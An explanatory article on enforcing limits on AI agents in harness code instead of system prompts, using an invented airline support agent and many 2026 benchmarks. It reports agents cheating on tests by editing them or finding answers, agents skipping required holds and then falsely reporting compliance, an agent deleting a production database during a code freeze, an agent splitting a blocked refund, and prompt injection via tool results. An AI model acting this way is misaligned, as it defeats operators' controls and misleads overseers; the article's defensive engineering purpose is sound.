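# Limiting AI agents in code: step and turn caps, fixed fallbacks and hard stops

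## What it means to put a limit outside the model

An AI agent is a language model that an ordinary computer program runs in a loop, so that the model can act as well as write. Software teams use agents to change code, finance teams use them on invoices, and some businesses let them answer customers, change bookings and make payments. Agents like these need limits on how long they can keep trying, what they can do without permission and when a person steps in. Builders can write these limits as instructions to the model, which it may or may not follow. A rule that exists only in the instructions is a prompt-only rule. Builders can instead use a code-enforced limit, which the surrounding program checks and applies whatever the model writes.

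Builders call the program around the model the harness. *What makes a harness a harness* (2026) defines it by four parts: a loop, an interface to tools, a way to manage what the model reads, and control mechanisms, meaning "limits, verification, and deterministic actions". By that definition, a program with no limits of its own is not a harness.

### The agent loop

A language model takes in text and returns text. It cannot open a booking or send money by itself, and Anthropic's *How tool use works*, a guide from the company that makes the Claude models, is blunt about this: the model only emits a structured request, and somebody's code has to carry it out. The cycle runs like this:

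1. The harness puts together the operator's written instructions (the system prompt), descriptions of the available tools and the conversation so far, and sends all of it to the model.
2. The model returns text for the user, or one or more tool calls, or both. A tool call is a structured request such as "cancel booking 123".
3. The harness runs each tool call, or refuses it.
4. The harness adds the results to the conversation and goes back to the beginning.

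The cycle ends when a reply arrives with no tool calls in it. That is the ordinary ending, at least; a reply can also break off because it reached a length limit or because the model declined the request, and the harness has to deal with those cases separately. *Agents' Last Exam* describes the same design in *Agents' Last Exam* (2026)

According to the appendix on harnesses, the loop in Claude Code, Codex and OpenClaw ends when the model returns an answer instead of another action.

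So the model determines when to stop unless a developer sets a limit in code. According to Anthropic's documentation for its Agent SDK, a kit for building agents, the loop runs without limits until Claude finishes on its own. This suits narrow tasks, but open-ended ones can run for a long time.

### An airline's agent, its steps and its turns

Take an invented airline whose support agent has three tools: it can look up, cancel and refund bookings. The airline and all its figures are illustrative. Its operator wants the agent to keep five rules:

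- verify the customer's identity before touching a booking
- make no refund over $200 without a person
- hand over after three failed attempts to understand the customer
- stay polite
- quote only published fare rules

A step is one model call together with any tool calls it requests. A turn consists of the customer's message and the agent's reply to it. For example, a verified customer asks to cancel Friday's flight and get her $120 back. The model requests a lookup, then a cancellation, then a refund, and finally writes a reply. The harness has called the model four times, so this turn took four steps.

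*Anatomy of an Agent Harness* (Joshi, 2026) uses the two words in nearly the same way, but many software kits do not. In Anthropic's kit, a "turn" is one pass through the loop, which is a step. OpenAI's *Running agents* treats a whole run of the loop as one turn of the application, yet lists "max-turn limits" among the ways a run can fail, which makes sense only if that limit counts something smaller. Anthropic's page also uses the other sense when it explains that a queued message starts a new turn and restarts the max-turns count.

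Confusing exchanges with model calls can cost money. A developer who sets Anthropic's `max_turns` to 3, intending to allow three exchanges with the customer, has allowed three model calls. The airline's agent would look up the booking, cancel it, pay the refund and then end with an error, so the customer would get her money but no reply. It is just as easy to make the opposite mistake and set a maximum of ten customer messages, which does nothing to prevent a single message from setting off hundreds of steps.

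### Where code can take over

Joshi calls the model's reply "a request, not a decision". Every pass through the loop goes through the harness, where code can enforce a limit.

A cap is a maximum on steps, time or money that code enforces. The natural place for it is just before a model call, when the harness can check what the run has used and skip the call if it has reached the cap. Choosing the maximum is a separate problem.

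The harness can check a tool call before running it, while there is still time to stop the action. A check at this point is a gate. *Google's Approach for Secure AI Agents* (Díaz, Kern and Olive, 2025) gives the example of a gate that blocks any purchase over $500 and asks the user to confirm one between $100 and $500. The airline's $200 rule has the same form. Developers can build gates with the hooks in Anthropic's kit, which are pieces of their own code that run at set moments, outside the text the model reads. Anthropic recommends hooks for actions that must always happen, whatever the model chooses.

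The harness can hold a reply before sending it, check the text, and replace it if necessary. A check like this could enforce the rule about published fares. But it isn't possible if the harness streams words to the customer as the model produces them, because she will have read the wrong baggage fee before any code can catch it.

The limits a builder can set outside the model depend on who runs the loop. Barking Iguana's *Putting Brakes on an Autonomous Agent*, a practitioner's blog post, compares a loop managed by a cloud provider with one the team writes itself. The managed loop enforces caps and lets the team's code refuse a tool call. That code receives the tool's name and input, but it can't see the current step number or the money spent so far. To enforce a rule such as "after step seven, check the spending first", the team has to write its own loop.

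### A sentence and a counter

The same post describes a scenario in which an agent is reconciling three hundred supplier invoices overnight when the supplier's system starts returning errors. The agent retries around forty times per invoice, changing the parameters slightly each time. By morning it has sent twelve thousand failed requests and reconciled nothing. The team first tries to fix this with a line in the system prompt telling the agent to give up and report back once a tool has failed three times.

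Barking Iguana calls that line a request. The model can still make a fourth tool call, because it has to judge whether the rule covers an error message slightly different from the last one, and the team wanted a model to make such judgments. The scenario is a teaching example, so it doesn't show how often real models break such a rule. That rate would have to be measured, but the line would still be a request even if the rate were very low.

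Here is the same rule as a counter:

```
failures = 0
while true:
    reply = call_model(conversation)
    if reply.tool_calls is empty:
        return reply.text              # the model asked for no more tools
    for call in reply.tool_calls:
        result = run_tool(call)
        append(conversation, call, result)
        if result.is_error: failures = failures + 1
        if failures == 3: return FIXED_REPLY    # no further model call
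```

The first line and the last two end the loop after the third failed call in a run, whatever the model writes. Without them, this is the default loop, and the only limit is the sentence in the prompt. If one reply asks for five tool calls at once and the first three fail, the program leaves the loop without running the other two.

The guarantee is narrow. The counter adds up all failures, so two failed lookups and one failed refund end the run even if the next attempt would have worked. That would be a false stop, where a limit cuts off work that would have been correct. The counter also depends on `run_tool` detecting errors. If the booking system returns its error page as ordinary text, the count doesn't go up. A larger program also has more paths through its loop, and one of the faults on Joshi's list is a path that continues the loop but skips the step counter, so the run never reaches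 its limit.

The airline's own rule about three failed attempts is harder to put into code than the invoice rule. The variable `failures` resets to zero with each new customer message, but failed attempts to understand a customer build up over several turns, so the count has to be stored with the conversation. A harness can detect a tool error but can't directly detect a misunderstanding, so something has to label the turn as failed. If the agent's own model does the labelling, the model still determines what gets counted, even though code keeps the count and applies the limit.

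### Stopping, handing over and falling back

The last line of the pseudocode ends the run and sets the message the customer will read, but it does not bring in a person. Builders tend to speak of "stopping" the agent when they mean some mixture of ending the run, choosing the message and handing over to a person. It helps to keep these three decisions separate.

Stopping ends the run. In a hard stop, code ends it immediately, without another model call. Handing over passes the conversation or task to a person. Falling back replaces whatever the model would have produced with a fixed fallback, which is a reply or action that someone wrote in advance.

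Any of them can happen without the others. If the airline's agent proposes a refund of $450, the harness can hold the request until a member of staff decides, then carry on. OpenAI tells developers to treat such an approval as a pause, after which the same run resumes, and distinguishes it from failures such as an exceeded limit. A run that stops without a fallback returns nothing, as with the customer who got her refund but no reply. Barking Iguana similarly argues that an empty table the morning after the overnight batch is nearly as bad as a run that never ends, so a stopped run should return whatever it finished and the reason it stopped.

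Refusing a tool call does not stop the agent. In Anthropic's kit, the model receives the refusal as the result of its call and, according to Anthropic, typically tries a different approach or reports that it could not proceed. For example, an agent whose $450 refund was refused might well request three refunds of $150.

Joshi asks that every turn end with exactly one recorded reason, so that anyone reading the history later can tell which decision the code took and whether the turn finished or failed. Even Joshi's own harness failed the checklist item on how turns end, and in one fault it recorded an interrupted reply as complete.

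### The reference monitor

The US Air Force faced a version of this problem more than fifty years ago. It wanted people with different security clearances to share one computer, but worried that someone with a legitimate account might write a program to get at other people's data. The operating systems of the time had controls against accidents but hardly any against malice.

Anderson (1972), in *Computer Security Technology Planning Study*, based the approach on a reference monitor, a mechanism that checks every attempt by a program to use data, another program or a device against a list of what its user may do. In *Computer Security Technology Planning Study. Volume 2*, Anderson credits the idea to work by Lampson, Graham and Denning, among others. The mechanism must be tamper-proof. The system must also invoke it every time, and any program not subject to it becomes part of the security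 apparatus and has to meet the same standard. Finally, it must be small enough for people to analyse and test completely, since otherwise they cannot know that it works. Anderson compared a commercial system of the day, the HIS 635 with its GCOS III operating system, with these requirements. The hardware confined each user's program to its own memory, but this check did not apply when the operating system acted on the user's behalf. The operating system could not itself serve as the monitor because, at 200,000 or 300,000 instructions, it was too large to analyse and test completely.

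In an agent, the model takes the place of the untrusted program, and bookings and money take the place of the files. *Ring-0 by Default* (Li, Huang and colleagues, 2026) applies Anderson's three requirements to current ways of restraining agents. Rules in a system prompt meet none of them. The model may not follow the rules, the customer's messages reach it in the same stream of text and can override them, and nobody can check in advance how a neural network will interpret them. Hooks that intercept tool calls meet the first two requirements and part of the third. This argument, which is based on how the parts fit together, explains why better wording cannot turn a prompt rule into a guarantee, but it doesn't show how often such rules fail in practice.

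A limit outside the model must also cover every tool that can produce the same result. Li and colleagues tested three coding agents and found checks that were present in one tool but missing from another, so an agent could use the command line to finish what its file tool had refused. The airline's system could easily have the same gap. Suppose the refund tool has a $200 gate, but the cancellation tool automatically returns the fare. A customer with a $900 ticket could then get the money back by cancelling, without the refund passing through the gate.

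Tampering can be just as undramatic. If the refund tool takes "identity verified: yes" as an argument, the model fills it in, and a customer who persuades the model gets past the check. Google's documentation for its Agent Development Kit separates the arguments that the model sets from the context that the developer's code sets, so that a tool can check the arguments against the context. The airline's login system should set the identity flag, where the model can't change it. Even then, the check is only as reliable as the login. Anderson had the same reservation about the reference monitor, which assumes that the system has correctly identified its users.

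A few lines of code are easy to check, but someone has to check them. *Build zero-trust AI agents with Google's Agent Development Kit* (Saboo and Dong, 2026) demonstrates a refund agent facing a customer who demands $10,000 for a $149 order. It rightly calls a refund limit in the system prompt a "soft constraint" and puts a check in front of the database. But the sample check blocks an update to the orders table only if the text "149.00" is missing from it. The check stops a refund of 10000.00, which is the case tested, but it would let through a refund of 10149.00 because that amount contains the same text, so a gate for the airline should compare numbers instead.

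Proof can provide stronger assurance than testing. *Agenra* (2026) presents a monitor for agents' tool calls, with machine-checked proofs for the functions in its core. But it acknowledges in its threat model that a monitor cannot enforce a rule that is missing from its policy. If the airline later gives its agent a tool for issuing travel vouchers and nobody writes a limit for it, even a gate that works perfectly will approve every voucher the model requests.

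## How often written instructions fail to bind

A model may break a rule written in its prompt, so a builder needs to know how often that happens. Several groups measured this in 2026, and their results ranged from models that broke a rule in most trials to models that never broke one. The rate depended on the model, the kind of rule, its wording and the length of the conversation, so the airline can't use one average figure for all five of its rules.

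### When the customer asks for what the rule forbids

The simplest test is to put a rule in the system prompt and then have the user ask for something that breaks it. *IH-BENCHMARK* (McCauley, Kan and Martin, 2026) ran 32 model configurations through 499 such conflicts, five times each. On average, the models followed the operator's rule 84.6% of the time.

The same researchers also tested whether stricter wording helps. For 99 scenarios, they wrote the rule in three ways. The plain version only states the rule. The second adds clauses that tell the model, among other things, to ignore attempts to override it. The third also prescribes the refusal the model must give.

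| Model | Plain rule | Rule plus warning | Rule, warning and scripted refusal |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 98.4% | 100.0% | 99.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 91.9% | 98.8% | 95.8% |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 70.1% | 88.6% | 41.1% |
| Qwen 3 235B | 33.1% | 70.6% | 82.0% |
| Mean of all 32 | 78.3% | 93.2% | 85.0% |

The warning clearly helped. The scoring changed along with the wording in the last column, so the drop there doesn't necessarily mean that stricter wording backfired. To pass, a model had to keep the rule and also give the prescribed refusal, so a model that refused in its own words failed. DeepSeek's fall to 41.1% may therefore be a poor measure of how often it did the forbidden thing. The result still suggests that a builder who needs an exact sentence sent to the customer should have code send it.

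Compliance also varied with the type of rule. Models stayed within permitted topics and opinions 93.8% of the time. They obeyed a ban on one named tool 89.5% of the time, but a ban on calling any tool only 53.2%. The airline's rule "make no tool calls until the customer has logged in" resembles that blanket ban, while its $200 refund rule is closer to a restriction on a tool's arguments, which models obeyed 91.5% of the time.

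A model that handles one kind of conflict perfectly may still fail at another. Claude Opus 4.6 resisted every instruction that the testers planted in the results of tool calls, a test on which the 32 configurations averaged 69.6%. But it followed the operator's rules about which tools to use only 81.6% of the time. All of these scenarios also contain a single user message, so they don't test whether a model keeps refusing when the user argues, as a customer with a non-refundable ticket will.

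### Handbooks, holds and a code freeze

Businesses tend to have several rules, often in a long document. *HANDBOOK.md* (Panavas, Minus and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on 65 office tasks in simulated companies, each task with its own handbook of 20 to 124 pages. Programs checked the files, mailboxes and calendars each agent left behind. The best of thirty configurations, Claude Fable 5 at its highest reasoning setting, passed 36.2% of trials.

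That figure understates how well the agents followed the rules. To pass, a trial had to meet all of about 13 criteria, most of which checked that the agent had done required work, so many failures were omissions. When Panavas and colleagues allowed one missed criterion, the leading models' scores roughly doubled. But the missed criterion was often a control, such as an approval or a hold.

The transcripts include several cases where an agent carried on although its written instructions required it to stop. One handbook required the agent to put a pharmacy request on hold if the patient's lab result was more than six months old. The result in the folder was one day too old, and its date was in the file name. Gemini 3.5 Flash sent the request to the insurer without opening the file, then reported that it had followed the procedure strictly. In another task, only two named people could authorise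 a dismissal, and the order came from a vice president who was not one of them. GPT-5.5 carried out the dismissal in every trial the researchers examined. In one trial, it searched for the authorisation, noted that there was none and went ahead.

A program could have made either check by comparing two dates or looking up a sender in a list of two names. Panavas and colleagues recommend enforcing hard controls outside the model for now. They also found that nearly every failed run ended with the agent confidently stating that it had followed the handbook, so an operator who audits an agent by reading its summaries will miss most breaches.

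In July 2025, Jason Lemkin, founder of the software community SaaStr, was building an application with Replit's coding agent and had declared a code freeze, during which the agent was to change nothing. Lemkin reported on X that the agent deleted the production database anyway. Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, replied that this should never have been possible and announced an automatic separation between development and production databases, to put production data out of the agent's reach. One incident can't establish how often agents break written instructions, but it shows how much damage a single breach can do when the agent is able to delete data.

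Agents can also finish the job correctly while breaking an instruction about how to do it. *MultiVerse* (Yang, Gun and colleagues, 2026) scored task completion and instruction-following separately for twelve models in five harnesses, on tasks across simulated versions of 35 services such as Gmail and Stripe. In the settings with extra instructions, 30.6% of failed attempts broke an instruction but passed every other check. The task writers had chosen instructions they expected to trip up a capable model, so an ordinary deployment should see fewer of these failures.

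The breakdown by type of instruction is more useful to someone deciding on a step cap. Instructions about procedure, such as avoiding redundant tool calls, were among those models broke most often. Even the most compliant model, GLM 5.2, violated 10.0% of them. GPT-6 Astra violated only 1.1% of the instructions about when to ask the user a question rather than carry on.

### Adding more rules

People often respond to a breach by adding a sentence to the system prompt, which gives the model one more thing to keep track of. In *Prompt Design at Scale*, Eliav (2026) asked five models for a short essay under 10 to 160 simultaneous rules, such as a required closing sentence or a forbidden word, and counted the essays that followed all of them. Claude Sonnet 5 followed every rule in 93.8% of essays with 10 rules, 75.0% with 20 and 23.8% with 40. At 80 rules, the abstract reports zero for every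 model, but the paper's table lists 1.9% for Gemini Flash and 0.6% for a small Qwen model, or about four perfect essays out of 800. At 120 rules, no essay followed them all.

Eliav tried formatting the prompt with headings and bullets, as plain text, as prose and as tables, and found no format that reliably did better. With 160 rules, moving the list from the system prompt to the user's message helped two models, hurt two and made no clear difference to the fifth.

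Models can fail well before 80 rules when the rules are harder. In *Large Language Models Can Follow Instructions, But Not Many at Once*, Vasileva (2026) tested 15 models on 36 kinds of writing rule, including avoiding a given letter and writing an exact number of paragraphs. The chance of following every rule fell below 50% at seven rules for GPT-5.5, the strongest model, and at three or fewer for twelve of the others.

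Most of an airline's rules are easier to follow than writing without the letter "e", and few of them apply to the same reply, so these curves don't predict how well a support agent would follow 40 rules. They are still evidence that adding rules to a system prompt can make the model follow each one less reliably. Moving a rule into code shortens the model's list, which should help it follow the rules that have to stay in the prompt, such as politeness.

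### Later in the conversation

A model may follow a rule at the start of a conversation and stop following it half an hour later. Zhu and Yuan (2026), in *When LLMs Forget What They Believe*, set one lasting rule early in a conversation, made related requests without repeating it, and then checked whether the model still applied it. In one example, they told GPT-5.4 at turn 9 never to recommend a product above $50, and at turn 17 it recommended headphones costing $349.

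A model can break a rule that it still remembers. Zhu and Yuan copied the conversation at the point of failure and asked the model, in the copy, to list its active rules. In 70 of 79 failures (88.6%), it could still state the rule it had just broken. A longer memory would not have prevented those failures, because the rule was already available to the model.

Overall success rates in conversations of 3 to 12 turns were 100% for DeepSeek-v4-Flash, 94.4% for GPT-5.4 and 62.4% for Gemini 3.1 Pro, which accounted for 47 of the 79 failures. Replies that kept the rule but botched the request also counted as failures, so these rates understate how often the models followed the rule. In a smaller test that measured only compliance with the rule and excluded Gemini, six models complied 94.4% of the time at turn 12 and 90.3% at turn 50, a modest decline based on only 72 trials at each length.

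Repeating the rule often helps, but not always. After a reminder, Gemini fully recovered in 53.2% of the cases it had failed, the lowest rate of any model tested, while GPT-5.4-mini recovered in both of its failed cases. Reminders also need to be updated when the user changes or withdraws a rule. When Zhu and Yuan deliberately kept inserting the old rule, the models followed it 74.3% of the time.

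Some rules hardly weaken over a long session. *ContextEcho* (2026) tested Claude Sonnet 4.6 late in a long coding session. The model still followed instructions that fixed the exact output, such as a one-word answer or a particular snippet of structured data, but not an instruction to answer without a preamble. Its replies under that instruction were 13.8 times as long as in a comparison conversation with filler in place of the coding history. This is one model in one session, but it suggests that a rule is more likely to lose its effect if it leaves room for interpretation, and such rules are also the hardest to put into code.

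### Counting and telling the time

Two of the limits builders most want are a maximum number of attempts and a maximum running time. Following either one requires tracking the attempts made or the time elapsed. A harness stores these in variables, but a model has to work them out again from the conversation each time it replies, unless something records them for it.

One idea for making written instructions bind is to have the model write out the current rules before each answer. Varshney and Yadav (2026) tested this in *StateWise* with Llama-3.1-8B, a small model, in 240 conversations where the user added, changed and withdrew rules. The model had to list which rules were in force and which the user had withdrawn. Its list matched the true one 0.3% of the time. It also followed only 58.7% of active rules, down from 79.3% when it answered without writing the list.

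Varshney and Yadav then trained the model to keep the list. It wrote the correct state in about 92% of turns in conversations like those it had trained on, but it followed withdrawn rules more than twice as often as before. They corrected this only with a further round of training, which contrasted replies that followed withdrawn rules with replies that did not. So a model can keep an accurate counter in its text and still fail to act on it.

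The recall test showed that larger models are much better at stating their rules, but they can still break them. At turn 50, the six models in Zhu and Yuan's smaller test recalled every numerical rule but complied with 79.2% of them. All five failures came from rules that required the model to count something within its own reply.

Time is even harder for a model to track, because the model does not run between messages. *Discrete Minds in a Continuous World* (2025) points out that a model can see the length of a user's message, but not whether the user spent ten seconds or an hour writing it. *Your LLM Agents are Temporally Blind* (2025) tested 18 models and found that they often failed to allow for the time between messages when deciding whether to call a tool. For example, when a customer returns from lunch, an airline agent might quote the seat price it looked up earlier instead of checking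 it again.

Sehgal, Guntuku and Ungar (2026), in *Real-Time Deadlines Reveal Fragile Temporal Adaptation in LLM Strategic Dialogues*, compared time limits with turn limits. Pairs of GPT-5.1 agents negotiated a job offer, and the software cut them off at the limit. The pairs reached a deal in 12 of 300 negotiations when they were told only at the start that they had four, five or six minutes, and in 97 when they were shown the remaining time at every turn. When the limit was five to nine turns, they reached a deal in 98% to 100% of negotiations.

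The last result is encouraging for prompts because the model paced itself well against a short turn limit. It doesn't show that the model would have stopped by itself, because the software stopped it in every version. The clock results support having the harness measure the time, tell the model how much is left so that it can wrap up, and end the run when the time is gone. Telling the model helped, but two thirds of the negotiations still ran out of time or otherwise ended without a deal.

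### From one turn to a whole conversation

Most of these studies report how often a model keeps a rule in a single reply or task, but an operator wants to know how many conversations will contain a breach. If a model keeps a rule with probability *p* in each turn, and the turns are independent, it keeps the rule throughout *n* turns with probability *p*ⁿ. At 99% per turn, the probability of keeping the rule for 20 turns is 0.99²⁰, or about 82%, so about 18% of 20-turn conversations contain at least one breach.

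The airline has five rules. Suppose that each applies in every turn and fails independently of the others. There are then 100 chances to fail in a 20-turn conversation:

| Rule kept in each turn | 20-turn conversations that break one given rule | 20-turn conversations that break any of five rules |
|---|---|---|
| 95% | 64% | 99% |
| 99% | 18% | 63% |
| 99.9% | 2% | 10% |
| 99.99% | 0.2% | 1% |

Real turns are unlikely to be independent. Most customers who ask about baggage never come near the refund limit, while someone with a $450 ticket and a family emergency may push against it in every message. Breaches are then concentrated in a few conversations. If a model breaks a rule in 1% of all turns, and every conversation has 20 turns, the share of conversations with a breach could be as low as 1%, if the model breaks the rule in every turn of those conversations, or as high as 20%, if no conversation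 has more than one breach. The 18% from the independence formula is close to the upper end of that range.

MultiVerse gives an idea of how strong such clustering can be, although it measured success at whole tasks. Agents succeeded in 49.2% of attempts. If each attempt had independently had that chance of success, they would have succeeded in all three attempts on about 12% of tasks. They did so on 32.9%, because some tasks were easy for some models and others were nearly hopeless.

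Vasileva found that failures to follow rules that apply to the same reply were almost independent, with an average correlation of 0.067 between pairs. Even so, multiplying a success rate averaged across different models gives an unreliable estimate of how often all the rules are kept. With eight rules, the 15 models kept each one about 41% of the time, which gives an estimate of less than 0.1% for keeping all eight (0.41 to the eighth power). The measured rate was 5.7%, probably because a few strong models supplied most of the successes.

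Another error runs in the opposite direction, because the formula assumes that the rate is the same at turn 20 as at turn 1, which a test of short conversations can't establish. In a pilot by Zhu and Yuan with 40 scenarios, GPT-5.4's success rate fell from 96.0% at turn 12 to 92.5% at turn 20 and 82.5% at turn 50. To get the real figure, an operator has to count breaches per conversation, using conversations as long and awkward as its customers' own.

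### How far better wording goes

The best evidence that wording still matters comes from *ImpossibleBench* (Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini, 2025), which gave coding agents tasks whose automatic tests contradicted the written specification. The agents were told to follow the specification, so they could pass the tests only by cheating, for example by editing the tests or writing code that detected a test and returned the expected answer.

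GPT-5 cheated 92% of the time on the easier set of tasks when the prompt was loosely worded. Cheating fell to 1% with a stricter prompt that told it to stop if the tests contradicted the specification, explain the problem and not try to get round the tests. The 92% rate therefore doesn't mean that GPT-5 ignores instructions.

The same prompt worked less well on another OpenAI model, o3, which still cheated 33% of the time. It also worked less well on harder tasks drawn from real software projects, where GPT-5 cheated 54% of the time under the strict wording and 66% under a looser version.

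Two changes to the program around the model reduced cheating more. In the first, the agent could submit a fixed phrase asking for human intervention, and the harness would end the run. GPT-5's cheating on the harder tasks dropped from 54% to 9%, though Claude Opus 4.1 improved much less. This method combines prompt and code, because the model still has to choose to submit the phrase. In the second, the researchers hid the tests, which cut successful cheating to nearly zero but also made the agents worse at ordinary tasks. Making the tests read-only hurt ordinary performance less and stopped agents from editing them, but it left other ways to cheat.

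Kouremetis, Dawson and colleagues (2026), in *Every Model Cheats*, tested 22 models on 23 security puzzles. With no instruction against cheating, the models tried to cheat on 33.0% of tasks, mostly by looking up published solutions or reading the answer from the test system. A plain instruction to solve the puzzles legitimately cut this to 18.6%. A sterner one, which listed the forbidden actions and threatened automatic failure, cut it to 8.5% without reducing the number of honest solutions.

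The averages hide at least one case in which cheating rose. Gemini 3 Flash cheated on 30.4% of tasks with no instruction, 69.6% with the plain instruction and none with the stern one. Some of that difference may be chance, since each model had only 23 tasks, but it is a good reason to test a new sentence in a prompt before relying on it. Kouremetis and colleagues call such prompts an effective first layer that costs essentially nothing, but say they do not replace controls on what the agent can reach.

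### When compliance is close to 100%

If the airline picks GPT-5.4, words its rules carefully and sees no breaches in testing, it has less reason to enforce those rules in code than it would with a model that fails one time in five. For some rules, it has no reason to. If the agent is slightly curt in one conversation out of a thousand, a program that tries to detect rudeness will probably do more harm by stopping conversations wrongly than the rudeness did. Code is still justified where a single breach is expensive, or where someone gains by causing one.

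GPT-5.4 made no errors on the 99 scenarios with the warning. If those scenarios were a random sample of what customers ask, the true failure rate could still be as high as 3%, at the usual 95% confidence level. Running each scenario five times does little to narrow that range, because it repeats the same situations.

Customers' requests are not a random sample either, because someone who wants a $450 refund can rephrase the request until it works, then share the wording that worked. At the 98.4% compliance rate that GPT-5.4 reached with plain rules, at least one of ten fresh attempts would succeed about 15% of the time if the attempts were independent. A gate that compares the amount with 200 returns the same result on every attempt.

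Suppose the refund rule comes up in 5,000 of the airline's conversations a day (an invented figure) and the agent follows it in 99.9% of them. The agent would still make five improper refunds a day. The 99.9% rate also applies only to one model with one prompt. If the airline changes either, it has to measure the rate again, whereas the comparison with 200 in code stays the same.

Code can also easily enforce the rules that models handle worst. Counting attempts, reading a clock and adding up money take a few lines each, which a reviewer can check by reading.

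## Choosing which rules go into code and which stay in the prompt

A program can compare a refund with $200, but it has no such test for politeness. Some rules that code could enforce would also block so many legitimate requests that they do less harm in the prompt. The airline therefore has to sort its rules one at a time, and three questions settle most cases:

1. Can a program decide, from data it can trust, whether an action or reply breaks the rule?
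2. What does one breach cost, and can anyone undo it?
3. How often would a rigid version of the rule be wrong?

### Sorting the airline's rules

Some rules are harder to check in code than they look. *NOMOS* (Yu, Kim and Choi, 2026) turned written policies into checks on tool calls and tested them on τ²-bench, a set of simulated customer-service conversations. The benchmark's airline policy requires the agent to list the details of a change and get the customer's "yes" before making it. A program can look for the "yes", but Yu and colleagues found no way for it to check that the agent had listed the details.

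Even the scope of a "yes" was open to interpretation. An agent without the checks broke the policy in 66.3% of the calls that changed data if a "yes" covers only one change, and in 36.8% if it covers every change the agent has just announced. A prompt can leave the rule ambiguous, but someone at the airline has to decide what it means before a programmer can put it into code.

The harm from breaking a rule varies just as much. An apology can make up for a curt reply. A refund paid to the wrong person may never be recovered, and once a stranger has seen a passenger's travel plans, nobody can undo the disclosure.

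Rigid rules can also block legitimate work. Yu and colleagues tested their checks against attacks in which text planted in a document or message tried to redirect the agent. On banking tasks, one rule allowed payments only to people the user had named or paid before. It blocked every payment to the attacker's account, but it also blocked payment of a legitimate bill because the account number appeared only in the bill itself. In a workplace chat program, a broader version of the rule cut successful attacks from 15 in 105 to none. It also cut the share of ordinary tasks the agent completed from 57.1% to 14.3%, which would make the agent useless to most operators.

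So the choice comes down to comparing two costs. Suppose that with the rule only in the prompt, the agent breaks it *b* times a day at a cost of *B* each time. A version in code would wrongly stop *f* requests a day at a cost of *F* each. Leaving aside upkeep, code is cheaper when

*b* × *B* > *f* × *F*

A politeness rule fails this test. Suppose the agent sends 10,000 replies a day, 10 of them curt, and a rudeness detector catches 9 of those but also flags 1% of the polite ones (illustrative figures). It would block about 100 good replies to stop 9 curt ones, and a blocked reply is probably more annoying than a curt one. The refund ceiling passes easily because the rule already requires a person for refunds above $200. Any refund the code stops should have gone to a person anyway, so *f* is close to zero.

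| Rule | Can a program tell? | Cost of one breach | When a rigid rule is wrong | Where it goes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Verify identity before touching a booking | Yes, if the login system supplies the answer | High; nobody can undo a disclosure | A real customer has lost access to her email | Code |
| No refund over $200 without a person | Yes, from the amount and earlier refunds | High; the money may be gone | Rarely, because staff can still approve it | Code |
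| Hand over after three failed attempts to understand | It can count, but something must label each failure | Low to moderate | The fourth attempt would have worked | Count in code, label from a model |
| Stay polite | No | Low | Often | Prompt |
| Quote only published fare rules | Partly | Moderate to high; the customer may act on it | The reply is correct but worded differently | Both |

The fare rule belongs partly in code and partly in the prompt. Code can fetch the published rule for the customer's ticket and give it to the model so that it doesn't have to work from memory. Where the exact wording matters, code can insert the published sentence into the reply unchanged and leave the model to explain it. Code can also check, before the reply is sent, that every dollar amount in it appears in the fare rule or the booking.

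That check would catch an invented $75 change fee but miss "you can change this flight for free" on a ticket that allows no changes, because the sentence contains no figure to compare. A second model could compare the meaning of the two texts, but it would also make some errors. The airline can reduce wrong fare quotes this way, but it can't guarantee there will be none.

### Strict rules left to the prompt

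In *From Alignment to Access Control*, Baracaldo (2026), a security researcher at IBM, calls relying on a prompt-only rule "Pretty Please" enforcement. Leaving the refund ceiling in the prompt would be an example. Baracaldo places each rule on two scales. One runs from strict to fuzzy definitions. The other runs from hard enforcement, which gives the same result every time, to soft enforcement, which depends on a model's output.

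A strict rule with hard enforcement, such as removing social security numbers by matching their pattern, is in the deterministic region. "Prevent hateful speech" has no exact test, so it belongs in the stochastic region, where a trained classifier catches some cases and misses others. The Pretty Please region contains strict rules that code could enforce but a builder has left to the prompt. Baracaldo puts the deletion of the Replit database there because ordinary access controls could have protected it. A semi-stochastic region covers systems that split a model's work into small pieces, check each one and redo those that fail.

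Under this scheme, the airline can leave politeness to a model, because no deterministic test of it exists. Baracaldo also does not object to describing a strict rule in the prompt, as long as something else enforces it. The $200 ceiling should appear in both the prompt and the code. With the limit in its prompt, the agent can tell a customer straight away that a colleague has to approve a larger refund, instead of promising the money and then being blocked by the check.

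Baracaldo recommends hard enforcement whenever the definition of a rule allows it. This is sound advice for database access, but it doesn't account for how often the rule would be wrong. Yu and colleagues had a language model extract rules from the τ²-bench policies, and 37% of the candidate rules for the airline and 13% of those for the shop had structural defects. One rule required the agent to authenticate the customer before any action. It blocked every tool until the customer was logged in, including the tools that identify the customer, so no conversation could have proceeded.

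Another rule had a sound structure but the wrong meaning. A telecom policy said to check that a bill was overdue before sending a payment request. The extracted rule banned payment requests while a bill was overdue, which is the only time they should be sent. Yu and colleagues replayed old conversations in which the agent had succeeded, and found that the rule would have refused 47 of 49 payment requests. *ToolGuardian* (2026) notes of its own rule-based system that a deterministic check with a wrong rule or a missing exception can still give the wrong decision. The check will then repeat that decision for every customer in the same position.

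### Rules that depend on earlier steps

*Runtime Governance for AI Agents* (Kaptein, Khan and Podstavnychy, 2026) explains more formally why putting a rule in a prompt does not enforce it. The paper defines a policy as a function of the agent's identity, the steps it has taken so far, the step it proposes next, and records shared with other agents. The function returns the probability that the proposed step breaks the rule, which is either 0 or 1 for a strict rule.

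A prompt makes forbidden steps rarer by changing which steps the model is likely to propose, but it doesn't check a step once the model has proposed it. A list of permitted tools does prevent actions, but usually based only on who is acting and which tool is requested. Kaptein and colleagues give the example of an agent that is allowed to read a database and send email. Each action is harmless alone, but reading confidential records and then emailing someone outside the company may be a leak. A fixed list can only allow both actions or block one of them entirely.

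A rule like this needs a check while the agent is running, because the steps it depends on don't exist beforehand. Checking the logs afterwards can reveal a breach but can't prevent it. Like Anderson's reference monitor, the check has to run every time, so it can't be a "check policy" tool that the model chooses whether to call.

Three of the airline's five rules depend on earlier steps. The agent has to verify the customer's identity before using the booking tools, and the handover rule depends on the number of failed attempts across turns. The refund ceiling has to apply to the total refunded on the booking, since the agent could otherwise split a $450 refund into three smaller ones. The harness can store three values (whether the customer is verified, the dollars refunded and the failed attempts) and update them as they change, instead of rereading the conversation at every step.

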